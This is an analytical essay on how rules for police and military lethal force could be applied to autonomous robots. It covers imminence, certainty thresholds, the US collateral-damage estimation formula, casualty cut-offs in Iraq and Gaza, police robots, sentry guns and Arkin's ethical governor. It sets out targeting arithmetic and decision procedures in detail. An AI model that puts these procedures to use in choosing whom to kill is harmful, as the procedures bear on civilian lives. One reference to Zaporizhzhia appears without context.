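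American courts judge police force by whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have used it. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect without probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned a driver whom an officer had stopped over unpaid tolls. As the car began to move, the officer jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later he began shooting, and he killed the driver. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer could reasonably have feared for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach because earlier events may show whether an ambiguous movement is threatening or innocent. It did not decide how to treat cases in which the officer created the danger himself. By the Court's reasoning, a robot should not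 judge people from only the last few frames of video.

None of these rules defines imminence as a number of seconds. *When Seconds Matter*, by Lexipol, a company that writes policies for US police departments, distinguishes an immediate threat, such as a pointed gun, from an imminent one, which is near and likely but may not have begun. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, summarises the US military's 2005 standing rules, which were still current when the handbook appeared. Similarly, these rules let troops use force in self-defence against a hostile act or "hostile intent", meaning chiefly a threat of imminent force, but "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". If time and circumstances permit, troops should try to calm the situation, though the rules don't require it.

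This flexibility has endangered civilians. Gaston (2017) cites an investigator who called US troops' use of self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012, and reports that military studies reached similar findings. Most European countries take a narrower view of self-defence, rooted in their domestic law, which can leave soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous threats. One British soldier told Gaston that this created a much higher risk of "guys going home in bodybags".

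The American rules also let troops attack a force that the US authorities have declared hostile, whatever its members are doing at the time. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) criticises imprecise rules for leading many soldiers to treat self-defence as the legal basis for force that the law of armed conflict already covers. A robot's programmers would have to keep the two grounds separate, because they call for different estimates. Attacking someone as an enemy fighter requires an estimate of the probability that he is one, while shooting him in defence of others requires an estimate of the probability that he is about to attack them. The second probability may be low for a fighter and high for a civilian.

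### Whether imminence matters in itself

If force is the only way to prevent a killing, it seems odd to make the victim wait until the killing is close. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019) therefore argues that criminal law should drop the imminence requirement and rely on necessity. The best-known case is that of Judy Norman, whose husband had beaten and burned her for years, forced her into prostitution and threatened to kill her. She shot him while he slept. In 1989 the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that she could not claim self-defence, because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat and she had had time to seek other help. Norman had refused to file a complaint when the police came, for fear of what her husband would do.

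Allhoff concedes that requiring imminence prevents some needless killing, because a distant threat may never materialise or the defender may find another way out. He discusses a Nebraska prisoner who stabbed a cellmate at night after the cellmate had threatened to rape him. The court denied the prisoner a self-defence claim because it feared legalising "preventive assaults" based on threats alone. Allhoff thinks the case should depend on whether the prisoner had another way to protect himself, and notes there was no evidence that he had reported the threat to the warden. In an Alaskan case, a fisherman armed himself after a colleague came at him with a hammer and threatened to kill him. The next morning, the fisherman found the colleague and shot him in the back. The court said that inevitable harm is not the same as imminent harm.

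On Allhoff's view, then, imminence is only evidence that force is necessary, and it isn't needed once necessity is known. Ferzan thinks this misunderstands self-defence, which is a limited right to respond to aggression. Someone who has not yet begun to attack is not an aggressor, however likely he is to become one. Imminence marks the point at which a plan or a disposition turns into an act. Without a requirement of imminence, Ferzan argues, self-defence would be hard to distinguish from other cases in which people harm someone to save themselves.

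The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, sets an intermediate standard. It requires force to be "immediately necessary" against an attack "on the present occasion", so the need for force must be urgent even if the harm is not imminent. For example, a person could disable an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements if holding off the whole group later would be impossible. Ferzan rejects this standard too, because it still bases the right to use force on the defender's need.

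The dispute would matter a great deal for a machine that predicted violence well. Suppose software puts a 99% probability on a man bombing a market next week, and tonight is the last chance to reach him. A drone would be permitted to kill him if necessity is enough, but not if Ferzan is right, because the man has not attacked anyone. Even a 99.9% probability would not change Ferzan's answer.

Allhoff's argument about people like Norman seems stronger, but it assumes that force is necessary. A machine would have to estimate whether it is, and for that it would need to know whether the police could arrest the man, whether the market could close and whether he might lose his nerve. The further off the harm, the more such possibilities there are, and a camera can detect few of them. States also have far more alternatives than a frightened woman in an isolated house. So there is a good case for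 keeping imminence as a separate condition for machines even if it is only a sign of necessity, because a machine would probably judge necessity less accurately by estimating it directly than by relying on imminence.

### What waiting adds to a certainty threshold

A sentry robot that guards people might be allowed to fire at someone once it is 90% certain that they are about to attack. It puts the chance that an approaching man is about to attack at 92%, so it may fire. One more observation, a few seconds later, will either raise the estimate to 99% or lower it to 30%. For the estimates to be consistent, the rise must happen in about 90% of cases, since 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 30% is about 92%.

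If the robot fires at once in 100 such encounters, it shoots 92 attackers and 8 people who were not going to attack. If it waits, it fires in about 90 encounters and shoots about one innocent person. In the other ten, it holds fire on three attackers and seven innocent people. It can keep watching those ten, so some of the three may still show that they are attacking in time for it to respond.

This assumes that force works as well after the delay as before, which may not be true if the man is carrying a bomb and walking fast. The table shows how the results of waiting change, assuming that an immediate shot always stops the attack.

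| Policy | Attacks stopped | Attacks not stopped | Innocent people shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at 92% | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait; later force always works | 89 | 3 | 1 |
| Wait; later force works 60% of the time | 53 | 39 | 1 |
| Wait; later force works 30% of the time | 27 | 65 | 1 |

A 90% threshold implies that a wrongful shooting is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. Waiting spares about seven innocent people, which therefore counts as much as stopping about 64 attacks. The break-even point is about 32%, so the robot should wait even if later force would work only 60% of the time, but fire at once if it would work only 30% of the time.

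That figure is low because 92% is barely above the threshold, so the robot gains little by firing at once. The figure also depends on how many people the attacker would kill. If the ratio of nine applies to an attacker who would kill one person, then for one who would kill five, sparing the seven innocent people is worth only about 13 stopped attacks. Waiting is then better only if later force would work at least 89% of the time. Many people would find even the first result hard to accept, since it has the robot wait when later force works 60% of the time, letting 39 attacks through to spare seven people. Anyone who objects to that should also object to the 90% threshold, because both follow from the same ratio.

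In this example, a threshold of 95% would also have made the robot wait, but a stricter threshold couldn't replace imminence altogether, because it protects only people whom the robot might have mistaken for attackers. Suppose the robot calculates a 99.9% probability that a man will attack in an hour. Any workable threshold would let it shoot him now, although guards could probably arrest him and he might change his mind. The imminence and last resort requirements protect him even though the robot's assessment is correct.

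The example also suggests a better way to set *T*, the longest delay that still counts as imminent. Designers could base it on how long the robot needs to stop the attack, rather than picking a fixed number of seconds. Suppose a man with a knife is walking at 1.5 metres a second towards someone 60 metres away. He could start running at 6 metres a second, and the robot takes two seconds to aim and fire. The robot can therefore hold fire until he is 12 metres from the person, plus a margin for a missed shot. Ignoring the margin, he takes 32 seconds to reach that point, which leaves time for six more observations at five-second intervals. If he were raising a rifle at 60 metres instead, the robot would have almost no time to wait, because he could kill from where he stood.

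The robot could also use those seconds to sound the warning that the United Nations principles require, switch on a floodlight, close a barrier or move between the man and the person he is approaching. A warning lets the robot observe how the man responds. Stopping and raising his hands would be more informative than continuing to walk, since a man who keeps walking may be deaf, drunk, frightened or unable to understand the language. The robot may make the same mistake in all six looks through the same camera, so a warning or a different sensor would often be more useful than another frame of video.

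### No life to defend

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, go further than Arkin's point that a robot can risk holding fire because it has no life to protect. They say that a robot "can and should value civilian lives above [its] own continued existence", and that self-defence could not excuse any civilian deaths it causes. They describe this as a condition for the machine to be ethical, but admit that nothing guarantees that anyone will build it that way. Their scheme still allows the robot to defend human soldiers who come under attack.

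The cost ratio also weighs against killing to protect a robot. If an attack endangers only the robot, stopping it just saves hardware. A state that thought a wrongful killing 1,000 times as bad as losing the robot would need 99.9% certainty before firing. Under police law, even complete certainty would not be enough, because officers may not kill to protect property. The Geneva Academy applies this to guarding, arguing that a machine that takes human guards out of danger also removes a main justification for deadly force, so a state cannot install one and keep the guards' old permission to shoot.

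Robots would also lack some permissions that people have. Many American states let a person who is under attack stand their ground even when they could safely leave, and nearly all states allow this at home. Allhoff traces these rules to ideas about honour and the home, and to the difficulty juries have in deciding whether someone could have known that retreat was safe. In one Florida case, a taxi driver shot a passenger who was coming at him with a knife, although he could have driven off. This was murder under Florida law, which the legislature then changed. These reasons don't apply to a robot, because it has no home or honour to defend and its logs could be used to check whether it had a way out. It should therefore retreat from danger if it can do so without abandoning anyone.

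Military rules are less clear on this point. The US standing rules of engagement define a hostile act to include force against "designated" property, so the government could in principle authorise a robot to fire to defend itself or another machine. In a war the issue often doesn't arise, because attacking an enemy fighter doesn't have to be justified as self-defence.

Some reasons against holding fire don't depend on the robot's self-preservation. A robot at a checkpoint may be the only barrier between an attacker and a barracks, so its destruction would leave the people inside unprotected. Opponents who learn that the robots wait before firing will exploit this by walking up to them, perhaps to steal their weapons. These are reasons to protect some robots, but only to the extent that people would suffer from their loss. A state could also address these problems by using cheaper robots and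 putting a second barrier behind the first, which seems preferable to letting an expensive robot shoot sooner.

### Whether the robot needs to kill at all

Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, accepts the claims of autonomous weapons' supporters that robots will aim better than soldiers, process information faster and take risks that soldiers cannot. Wood concludes that such a robot would hardly ever need to kill, because it could get close enough to shoot an enemy in the leg or take his rifle away. An army wins by leaving its opponents unable to fight, and wounding or disarming them achieves this as well as killing them does. The law of armed conflict forbids weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and Wood argues that if a robot could win without killing, building it to kill would violate this ban.

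He adds that the case is even stronger when the robot fights insurgents. They are harder to tell from civilians, so more of the people the robot shoots will be innocent. States that call insurgents criminals should also try to arrest them, as police would when raiding a gang's hideout. If killing were necessary, the robot could ask a human for permission, and would no longer be autonomous at that moment.

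Among the objections Wood considers is that robots should use the least force necessary, which will sometimes mean killing. He accepts this in theory, but doubts that a machine could judge the minimum, which requires weighing harms against benefits in a confused situation. Another objection is that armed drones carry missiles, which can't be aimed to wound rather than kill. Wood replies that the drone could request permission as soon as it detected an enemy, and a human could grant it in advance for the whole engagement. He adds that a Hellfire missile cost about $117,000 while a rifle round costs cents, so small drones with light guns might be the better weapon.

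A more basic objection is that the law lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because of who they are, even when killing them isn't necessary. Wood answers that the law still prohibits violence that serves no military purpose, and that his argument concerns the rules on weapons, not those on soldiers' conduct. This is probably the weakest part of his case. Armies have long used rifles that can wound or kill depending on where the soldier aims, and the ban on unnecessary suffering has not made rifles illegal. It isn't obvious why the same rifle would become illegal when a machine aims it. Wood's best answer is that a machine that never missed would kill a much larger share of the people it shot. He cites a 1997 Red Cross proposal to count a weapon as excessive if more than 25% of the people it hit died in the field.

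Shooting to wound also has practical problems. A man with a shattered knee can still fire a rifle or press a detonator, and a bullet in the thigh can kill within minutes. Wood acknowledges that some of the people his robots wound would die. He also concedes that he has no direct reply if lethal robots prove more effective, except that states must demonstrate this before deploying them. If the radio link fails, his robot cannot choose to kill. He accepts that civilians or friendly troops may sometimes die as a result, but he expects fewer deaths overall.

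His conclusion fits policing better than war. Police law already requires the mildest means that will work, and a robot that doesn't need to protect itself can use means that are slower and riskier to itself than an officer can. The main exception is an attack on someone else that only a lethal shot can stop.

The cost formula gives a lower threshold for milder weapons because a mistake with them does less harm. A robot might therefore use pepper spray at 60% certainty and a gun only at 99%, and it would then hurt many more innocent people than a robot with only a gun. The Geneva Academy describes a riot-control robot that could fire more than 700 pepper rounds a minute. It also warns that stopping someone even briefly can count as depriving them of liberty, which brings further legal duties that would be hard for a machine to fulfill.

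### Police robots

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill Micah Johnson, probably the first such killing by American police. Johnson had shot dead five officers and then held out in a college building for hours while negotiators tried to persuade him to surrender. The police fixed about a pound of explosive to the arm of a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it to the other side of a wall from him and detonated the explosive. The police chief said every other option he saw would have exposed his officers to grave danger. A grand jury later declined to charge anyone.

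Johnson was plainly dangerous, and he had told negotiators that he wanted to kill more officers. It is harder to say whether the threat was imminent when the robot reached him. He was cornered, and the officers could have stayed behind cover for longer, though he might have broken out or shot someone who came into view. The robot allowed the police to kill him without going near him, but being able to stay at a distance could equally have been a reason to wait longer, or to try gas or a stun device first.

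In 2022, San Francisco's police proposed a rule for such cases. They could use robots as a deadly option only when the risk of loss of life was imminent and outweighed any other available force. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors approved a version that also required officers to have tried or considered alternatives, and allowed only a few senior commanders to make the decision. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later and barred the lethal use of robots while a committee reconsidered the policy. The proposed robots were remotely controlled and would have carried explosives rather than guns. The wording was close to ordinary police law, but that apparently did little to reassure opponents, who objected to arming the robots at all.

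During a standoff in Barnstable, Massachusetts, in March 2024, state police sent a four-legged robot into a house where a man had barricaded himself with a rifle. He shot the robot three times and disabled it. Nobody had to shoot back, and the police later used tear gas and arrested him. An officer in the robot's place would probably have had to fire, and could lawfully have done so.

### Armed sentries

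A sentry gun that fires on its own could kill someone who poses no imminent threat, because its designers may treat crossing a line as an attack. The Geneva Academy quotes an engineer at Samsung, which helped to develop a sentry gun for the border between the two Koreas: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." But North Korean defectors have crossed that border, and a South Korean civilian once did too. Israel reportedly planned "automated kill zones" 1,500 metres deep along the Gaza fence, using networked sensors and remotely controlled machine guns.

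The closest precedents come from mines. East Germany lined its western border with mines and with fragmentation devices set off by tripwires. Its former border commander later argued that fences kept people from entering by accident, signs marked the danger, and everyone who tried to cross knew the risk. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2001 that the system flagrantly violated human rights and that the deaths were in no sense the result of "absolutely necessary" force. The ruling doesn't settle whether every robot sentry would be unlawful, because East Germany was killing people for trying to leave, a purpose that could never justify deadly force.

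A Turkish case from 2006 is closer to an ordinary guard post. Soldiers had laid mines around their station, put up a fence and signs, and told the nearby village about the mines. A boy followed his sheep into the minefield and lost a leg. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect the soldiers, but found the precautions clearly insufficient on land where the village grazed its animals. Signs and fences therefore help a state's case but are not enough by themselves.

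A sentry robot with a good camera could have recognised the boy, but never mistaking a shepherd for an intruder would not be enough to satisfy human-rights law, because intruders also have a right to life. The European court has also ruled on shootings along the ceasefire line in Cyprus. The Geneva Academy reads these judgments as requiring the authorities to decide whether killing the particular person is absolutely necessary, even if that person has entered a forbidden zone, ignored a warning, appears to be carrying a weapon or is wearing an enemy uniform. One of the people killed was a Cypriot guard who had crossed the line to greet his Turkish counterpart, and he would have fit the target profile "person in enemy uniform inside the zone".

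The Geneva Academy concludes that, outside combat, a person must take an active part in each use of force. It argues that the law requires someone to decide about a real person at the time, whereas an algorithm settles the question in advance for hypothetical people. This is convincing for a mine or a tripwire, which responds only to weight or contact. It is less obviously right for a robot that would watch a person, warn him, wait and estimate whether he was about to kill someone, because it would be responding to what he did. But the robot's designers would still have had to anticipate every possible reason to hold fire, for example that the person was a guard who only wanted to say hello.

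The Geneva Academy, drawing on Heyns, leaves open one possible use of autonomous lethal force. A hostage-taker shows himself for a split second, too briefly for a human sniper to react, and a machine set to detect his face fires. People have already decided that he may be killed and that nothing else will save the hostages, and they supervise the machine throughout, so it determines only when to fire. Most sentry duty is very different, because nobody knows beforehand who will come to the fence or why.

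## Limits on the expected harm to bystanders

A machine can still kill bystanders even if it identifies its target correctly and waits as long as it safely can. The third condition of the rule, *h* ≤ *H*, limits that risk. Its closest equivalent in the law of armed conflict is the principle of proportionality. Additional Protocol I bans attacks whose expected incidental harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

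Both sides of this comparison are forecasts, so a strike can turn out terribly and still have been lawful. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in west Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. Bad weather had kept the military from watching the building by video for two days beforehand. The investigating officer wrote that the general would have refused the strike if he had known. Defense Daily considers that the strike did not break the Protocol's rule.

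It is fair to judge commanders by the harm they expected, but a commander who doesn't look for bystanders won't expect to harm any. The law therefore also requires feasible precautions. A robot's designers have to deal with this problem explicitly, by giving it a default estimate of the number of people it can't see. A program that counts only visible people would put the expected harm inside a full apartment block at zero, because its camera can't see through the roof.

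### How armed forces estimate the harm

Armed forces already use such figures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US method in its last public version, which a classified one has since replaced. It consists of five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
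3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

To answer the second question, analysts draw a circle around the target. They set its radius using weapons tests and computer models, and allow for the weapon missing. If the circle contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analysts go to the next of five levels, where they try to shrink the circle by restricting the attack, for instance to a guided bomb that explodes underground. A "low" estimate can still leave bystanders at risk, because at the first three levels the radius marks the distance at which a person standing in the open has a 10% chance of serious wounds. Twenty people just outside the circle could each face a 9%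 risk, which amounts to nearly two expected injuries, but the analysts would not count them.

Only the fifth level counts people. For each building the formula is

*casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor for people indoors is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the circle and 0.25 if the building is only in the outer half. Suppose a two-storey house measuring 50 feet by 30 reaches the inner half, and a bomb would affect half of the house, or 1,500 square feet of floor space. If the tables list four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day, the estimate is six casualties at night and 1.5 by day, which the analyst rounds up to two. If the limit is three, the analyst would mark the target "day attack only".

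A machine could do this arithmetic instantly. An August course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the casualty worksheet and the radius tables among its materials, so the method is still current in outline. But the US military has never meant the result to decide anything by itself. Under the 2015 instruction, officers should not treat the estimate as an exact science or use it as the sole reason for holding fire on a lawful target. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' centre for doctrine, likewise calls the estimate a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework.

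### Casualty cut-offs

The limit in the example is a casualty cut-off. Under the 2015 method, the defense secretary or the president had to approve any strike whose casualty estimate exceeded the cut-off, unless they had delegated that power.

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the cut-offs began. On 7 October 2001 a Predator drone found Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, outside his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him weren't civilians. Commanders then wanted a number agreed in advance, so that a general could answer the lawyers with, in Gersten's words, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in". (NCV is the military's abbreviation for the cut-off.)

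Reports give these figures:

| Place and period | Targets | Civilians per strike |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | US targets generally | 30 |
| Iraq and Syria, until late 2016 | Most US targets | 0 |
| Iraq and Syria, 2015–16 | US targets, with a superior's approval | about 15 |
| Gaza, before October 2023 | Low-ranking militants | 0 |
| Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | A wide range of military targets | up to 20 |
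| Gaza, early in the war | Some senior commanders | more than 100 |

The American figures come from Defense Daily. For Gaza, the two main investigations rely heavily on unnamed soldiers and officials. In April 2024 the magazine +972, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, cited two sources who said that the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative marked by Lavender, an AI system, and had previously allowed none. Kingsley (2024) reports in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people per strike.

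The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2024) that it follows the rules of proportionality, uses no AI system to identify terrorists, and uses Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to ThePrint, it acknowledged to *The New York Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its methods had been lawful throughout.

The US military dropped cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that they had not been "effective or useful". Gersten's experience partly supports him. When Gersten called General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a cut-off of 15, Austin always told him to do what he thought best. David Deptula, a retired general, argues without giving figures that a cut-off of zero backfires because it prolongs the war and gives the enemy time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group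 that tracks civilian deaths, replies, also without figures, that lower cut-offs lead to fewer deaths and force distant commanders to think about the people on the ground.

A cut-off can also be treated as permission to cause any harm below it. Gersten's general, whose cut-off is six, says "I'm in" when there are four bystanders, although four deaths might be excessive for a minor target. A human commander is supposed to notice this. A machine with *H* set at six would fire at a supply truck as readily as at a missile launcher, unless someone had set a lower figure for trucks.

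### Where the estimates fail

The 2015 method leaves out weapons that malfunction, passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, and secondary explosions. Secondary explosions caused most of the deaths in Mosul and in Hawija, Iraq, where Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in 2015 and the munitions inside blew up, killing about 70 civilians. Ministry documents described by DutchNews.nl (2020) show that military chiefs heard that the effects could exceed the official estimate, but judged the expected knock-on effect "not excessive" and went ahead.

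Estimates also go out of date. Just Security describes a coalition strike on a building that had housed Islamic State members and their families. The strike came seven weeks after the collateral damage estimate. By then the fighters had apparently gone, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing nearby. The strike killed everyone in the building. A machine could improve on current practice because its sensors can check the target again seconds before impact. In this case, they might have detected people carrying out their belongings.

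The population figures can be poor. Marc Garlasco, who helped select targets for the Iraq war in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team used old census data. He added that the Pentagon does not check predicted deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon said that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes, but that compiling statistics on how well a particular software tool protects civilians is generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and pointed to known gaps between predictions and outcomes.

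The prospects for such checks have since worsened. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut its civilian protection centre from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm, while the centre developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. In August 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that a partial restoration was possible. Without records of who died, nobody can check whether attacks that a machine estimated would cause two casualties usually cause two or ten.

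The 2015 instruction requires no estimate for guns that soldiers aim directly, from machine guns to tank cannon, because the danger comes from where the rounds land rather than from a blast. This gap matters especially for robots, since a robot sentry with a machine gun would be exempt. A harm limit for such a robot would need a different calculation, based on who is standing beside and behind the target.

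Casualty estimates also leave out the chance that the target is the wrong one. The Joint Chiefs name misidentification as the cause of most collateral damage incidents. Suppose a drone is 95% sure that a car on an empty road carries four fighters. The estimate of incidental harm is zero, but the expected number of civilian deaths is 5% of four, or 0.2. A state could include these expected deaths in *h*, so that doubt about a crowded target would count for more than the same doubt about a lone man.

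### Expected harm and the worst case

Even an accurate estimate of the average would omit how widely the possible outcomes vary. Suppose one attack is certain to kill one bystander, while another has a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing 100. The expected harm is one death in both cases, so a rule based only on *h* must treat them alike.

A hundred attacks of the first kind kill exactly 100 bystanders. A hundred attacks of the second kind also kill 100 on average, but there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that 100 people die and a 26% chance that 200 or more die, assuming the attacks are independent.

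It isn't obvious which attack is worse. The first is certain to kill one person, perhaps a caretaker the operators can see on their screen, while the second exposes 100 people to a 1% risk each, which many would find fairer. But killing 100 people at once can wipe out whole families and leave nobody to care for the survivors. A practical reason to be warier of the second attack is that nobody can estimate a 1% chance of disaster very well. If the true chance is 3%, the expected harm is three deaths rather than one, whereas an error of two percentage points in the first attack would hardly change its expected harm.

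A cap on worst cases would add a fourth condition:

*P*(*N* or more bystanders die) ≤ *ε*

where *N* is the size of the disaster and *ε* the highest acceptable chance of it. The limit on the average already provides some protection, because the chance of *N* or more deaths can never exceed *h*/*N*. With *H* at one, the rule could allow a 5% chance of 20 deaths or a 1% chance of 100. A cap of 0.1% on 20 or more deaths is 50 times as strict as that. The attack that surely kills one person would pass it, and the gamble would fail.

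*ε* can't be zero, since any bomb may go astray and hit a crowded market. A single cap also doesn't depend on how bad the disaster is. A 0.05% chance of 1,000 deaths would fall under the cap above and add only half a death to the expected number of deaths. A state could instead use several caps, for example 0.1% for 20 deaths and 0.01% for 200.

At Hawija, a cap would have required the officers to estimate how likely a much larger explosion was, not just note that it could happen. Whether the cap would have stopped the attack depends on their estimate. A machine could seldom make such an estimate, because it can't see what a building contains. The most workable form of the cap may be a ban on firing, without a person's approval, near a listed set of places where nobody can rule out a disaster, such as fuel depots, munitions stores and buildings that no one has watched recently. The list would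 have included the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia.

Limits on single strikes also don't limit the total number of bystanders endangered. According to ThePrint, *The New York Times* found that Israel had removed a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger. With a limit of 20 people per strike, 100 strikes in a day could endanger 2,000 people without any officer exceeding his authority. A fleet of machines would need a shared count of the people endangered, and a machine that lost contact would need its own fixed portion of the permitted total.

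### Whether lives and military advantage can be compared

These limits assume that someone can choose *H*. The main objection is that no value of *H* can be correct, because there is no common scale for comparing lives with military advantage, such as civilian deaths with the destruction of a bridge. Gersten makes a similar complaint from a soldier's point of view, blaming lawyers for trying to "quantify the morality" of decisions that commanders spend their careers learning to make.

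The usual reply is that commanders compare harm to bystanders with military advantage anyway. The law requires them to, and Gersten did it himself. He says the cut-off would have been 30 bystanders for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

Military advantage and civilian harm can be compared without a common scale. The investigating officer in Mosul didn't need a formula to see that killing two snipers did not justify more than 100 civilian deaths. Few people would call one civilian death excessive if the attack destroyed a rocket launcher that was about to fire on a hospital. Cases between these extremes are harder to judge. Suppose a commander cannot say whether destroying a certain bridge justifies five civilian deaths. If five deaths exactly balanced the military advantage, four would clearly be acceptable. But most people would be just as unsure about four,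 which suggests that no precise number of deaths balances the advantage.

If the accounts of Gaza are right, the number of civilian deaths the army would accept to kill a low-ranking militant rose from zero to as many as 20 within a day. Killing him may have become more useful once the war had begun, but it's hard to believe that his military importance grew that much. The army had more probably become willing to accept more harm. Commanders' practice therefore shows that people can set limits, but gives little reason to think that they set the right ones.

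This rules out giving a machine a formula that converts military advantage into lives and letting it determine what is excessive, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling on expected harm. A government could set the ceiling, *H*, low enough that hardly anyone would call the harm excessive, and leave the disputed cases to people. It would have to forgo some lawful attacks. The problem is smaller in police work, where force may be used only to protect life, so both sides of the comparison are lives. That still doesn't entitle an officer to sacrifice one bystander to save two.

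### What a machine could calculate and what people must tell it

With good tables, a machine could calculate how far blast and fragments will reach. It could count the people in view and compare weapons, angles and aiming points to find the least harmful option. It would do this faster than an analyst and with more recent information. People would have to tell it how many occupants to assume in each kind of building and anything they know about what is stored there.

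They would also have to supply the value of the target, because a camera can't observe it. A tank that blocks the only road to a besieged town matters a great deal today and perhaps not at all tomorrow, when the relief column has taken another route, though the tank looks the same on both days. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys attempts to program ethics into machines and concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality. Arkin's design avoids these inferences by looking up the acceptable harm in a table that people have filled in.

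Trsek (2014), a US Air Force officer, supports autonomous weapons in *Cutting the Cord* but wants humans to control which variables the machine considers, how much weight each one has and what thresholds it must meet. Whoever accepts a greater risk in these settings would then be responsible for it. This is a sensible division of labour, but choosing the settings is difficult because each figure is a judgement about a future attack that the person choosing it won't see.

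Two precautions would make the judgement easier. Each value of *H* should expire after a few hours or when the battle changes, since the military advantage that justified it may have disappeared. The commander should also set *H* for the least valuable target that fits the profile. If the profile is "military vehicle", the machine may find a missile launcher or a truck full of blankets, so *H* has to suit the truck. When the estimated harm exceeds *H*, a human officer can telephone a superior, as Gersten did, but a machine without a radio link can't, so it should hold fire.

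## Building the limits into software: the ethical governor and its successors

Arkin built his ethical governor in 2009 with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at Georgia Tech, as an early attempt to enforce limits such as *c* and *H* in software. The US Army paid for the work. Dennis and Fisher (2018) report in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the governor is generally credited as the first working program to reason explicitly about ethics. Its name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits.

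The governor sits between the weapons and the software that proposes attacks. It doesn't pick targets, but it can let a proposed attack through, change the weapon or the aiming point, or block the attack. If it blocks one, the robot carries on with its mission and the operator learns which rule prevented the attack.

### How the governor decides

The robot's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty, λ. The governor compares λ with a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission. λ corresponds to *p* and τ to *c*, so choosing τ raises the same problems as choosing *c*. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, though the design would let it manoeuvre to get a better view.

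Once a target passes, the program writes down what it knows as short statements, for example that the target is inside the kill zone (the area where the mission allows attacks) or near a medical facility. The rules are logical formulas built from these statements. The rule protecting cultural sites combines "target identified" with "target near a cultural landmark" and applies when both are true. Every rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. The program then works through three steps:

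1. It checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
2. It looks for an active obligation to use force, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It searches for a weapon and a release position that keep incidental harm within a limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

The robot may go through these steps only while it has authority to use lethal force and someone has accepted responsibility. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.

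The second step makes the governor stricter than the law of armed conflict, which permits attacks on enemy fighters but does not require them. Without an order to attack a passing patrol, the robot lets it go. But Arkin designed the governor for war, and it has no equivalent of *T*. A version for guards or police would also need a prohibition against firing at anyone who poses no imminent threat, and software that could determine whether someone poses one.

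The search in the third step starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The program goes through the release positions from which that weapon would work and discards any that would violate a prohibition, for instance because a hospital lies within the blast. It estimates the deaths and damage for the rest, keeps the position with the least, and compares the result with a table:

| Military necessity of the target | Most incidental harm allowed |
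|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the harm is too great, the program moves to a less effective weapon and searches again.

The values in the table were hypothetical, and anyone building a real version would have to decide how many deaths count as "low". At level 5 the table sets no ceiling, so only the list of prohibitions protects bystanders. The search is also flawed because it stops at the first weapon that satisfies the table. It finds the least harmful position for that weapon but doesn't check whether another weapon would do less harm. In the US casualty method, that check comes before anyone counts casualties.

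### Two simulated missions

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that searched for enemy forces in two kill zones. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12s, which are 500-pound guided bombs. The team set the attack software to fire at every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain. The targets were small groups with a military necessity of 2.

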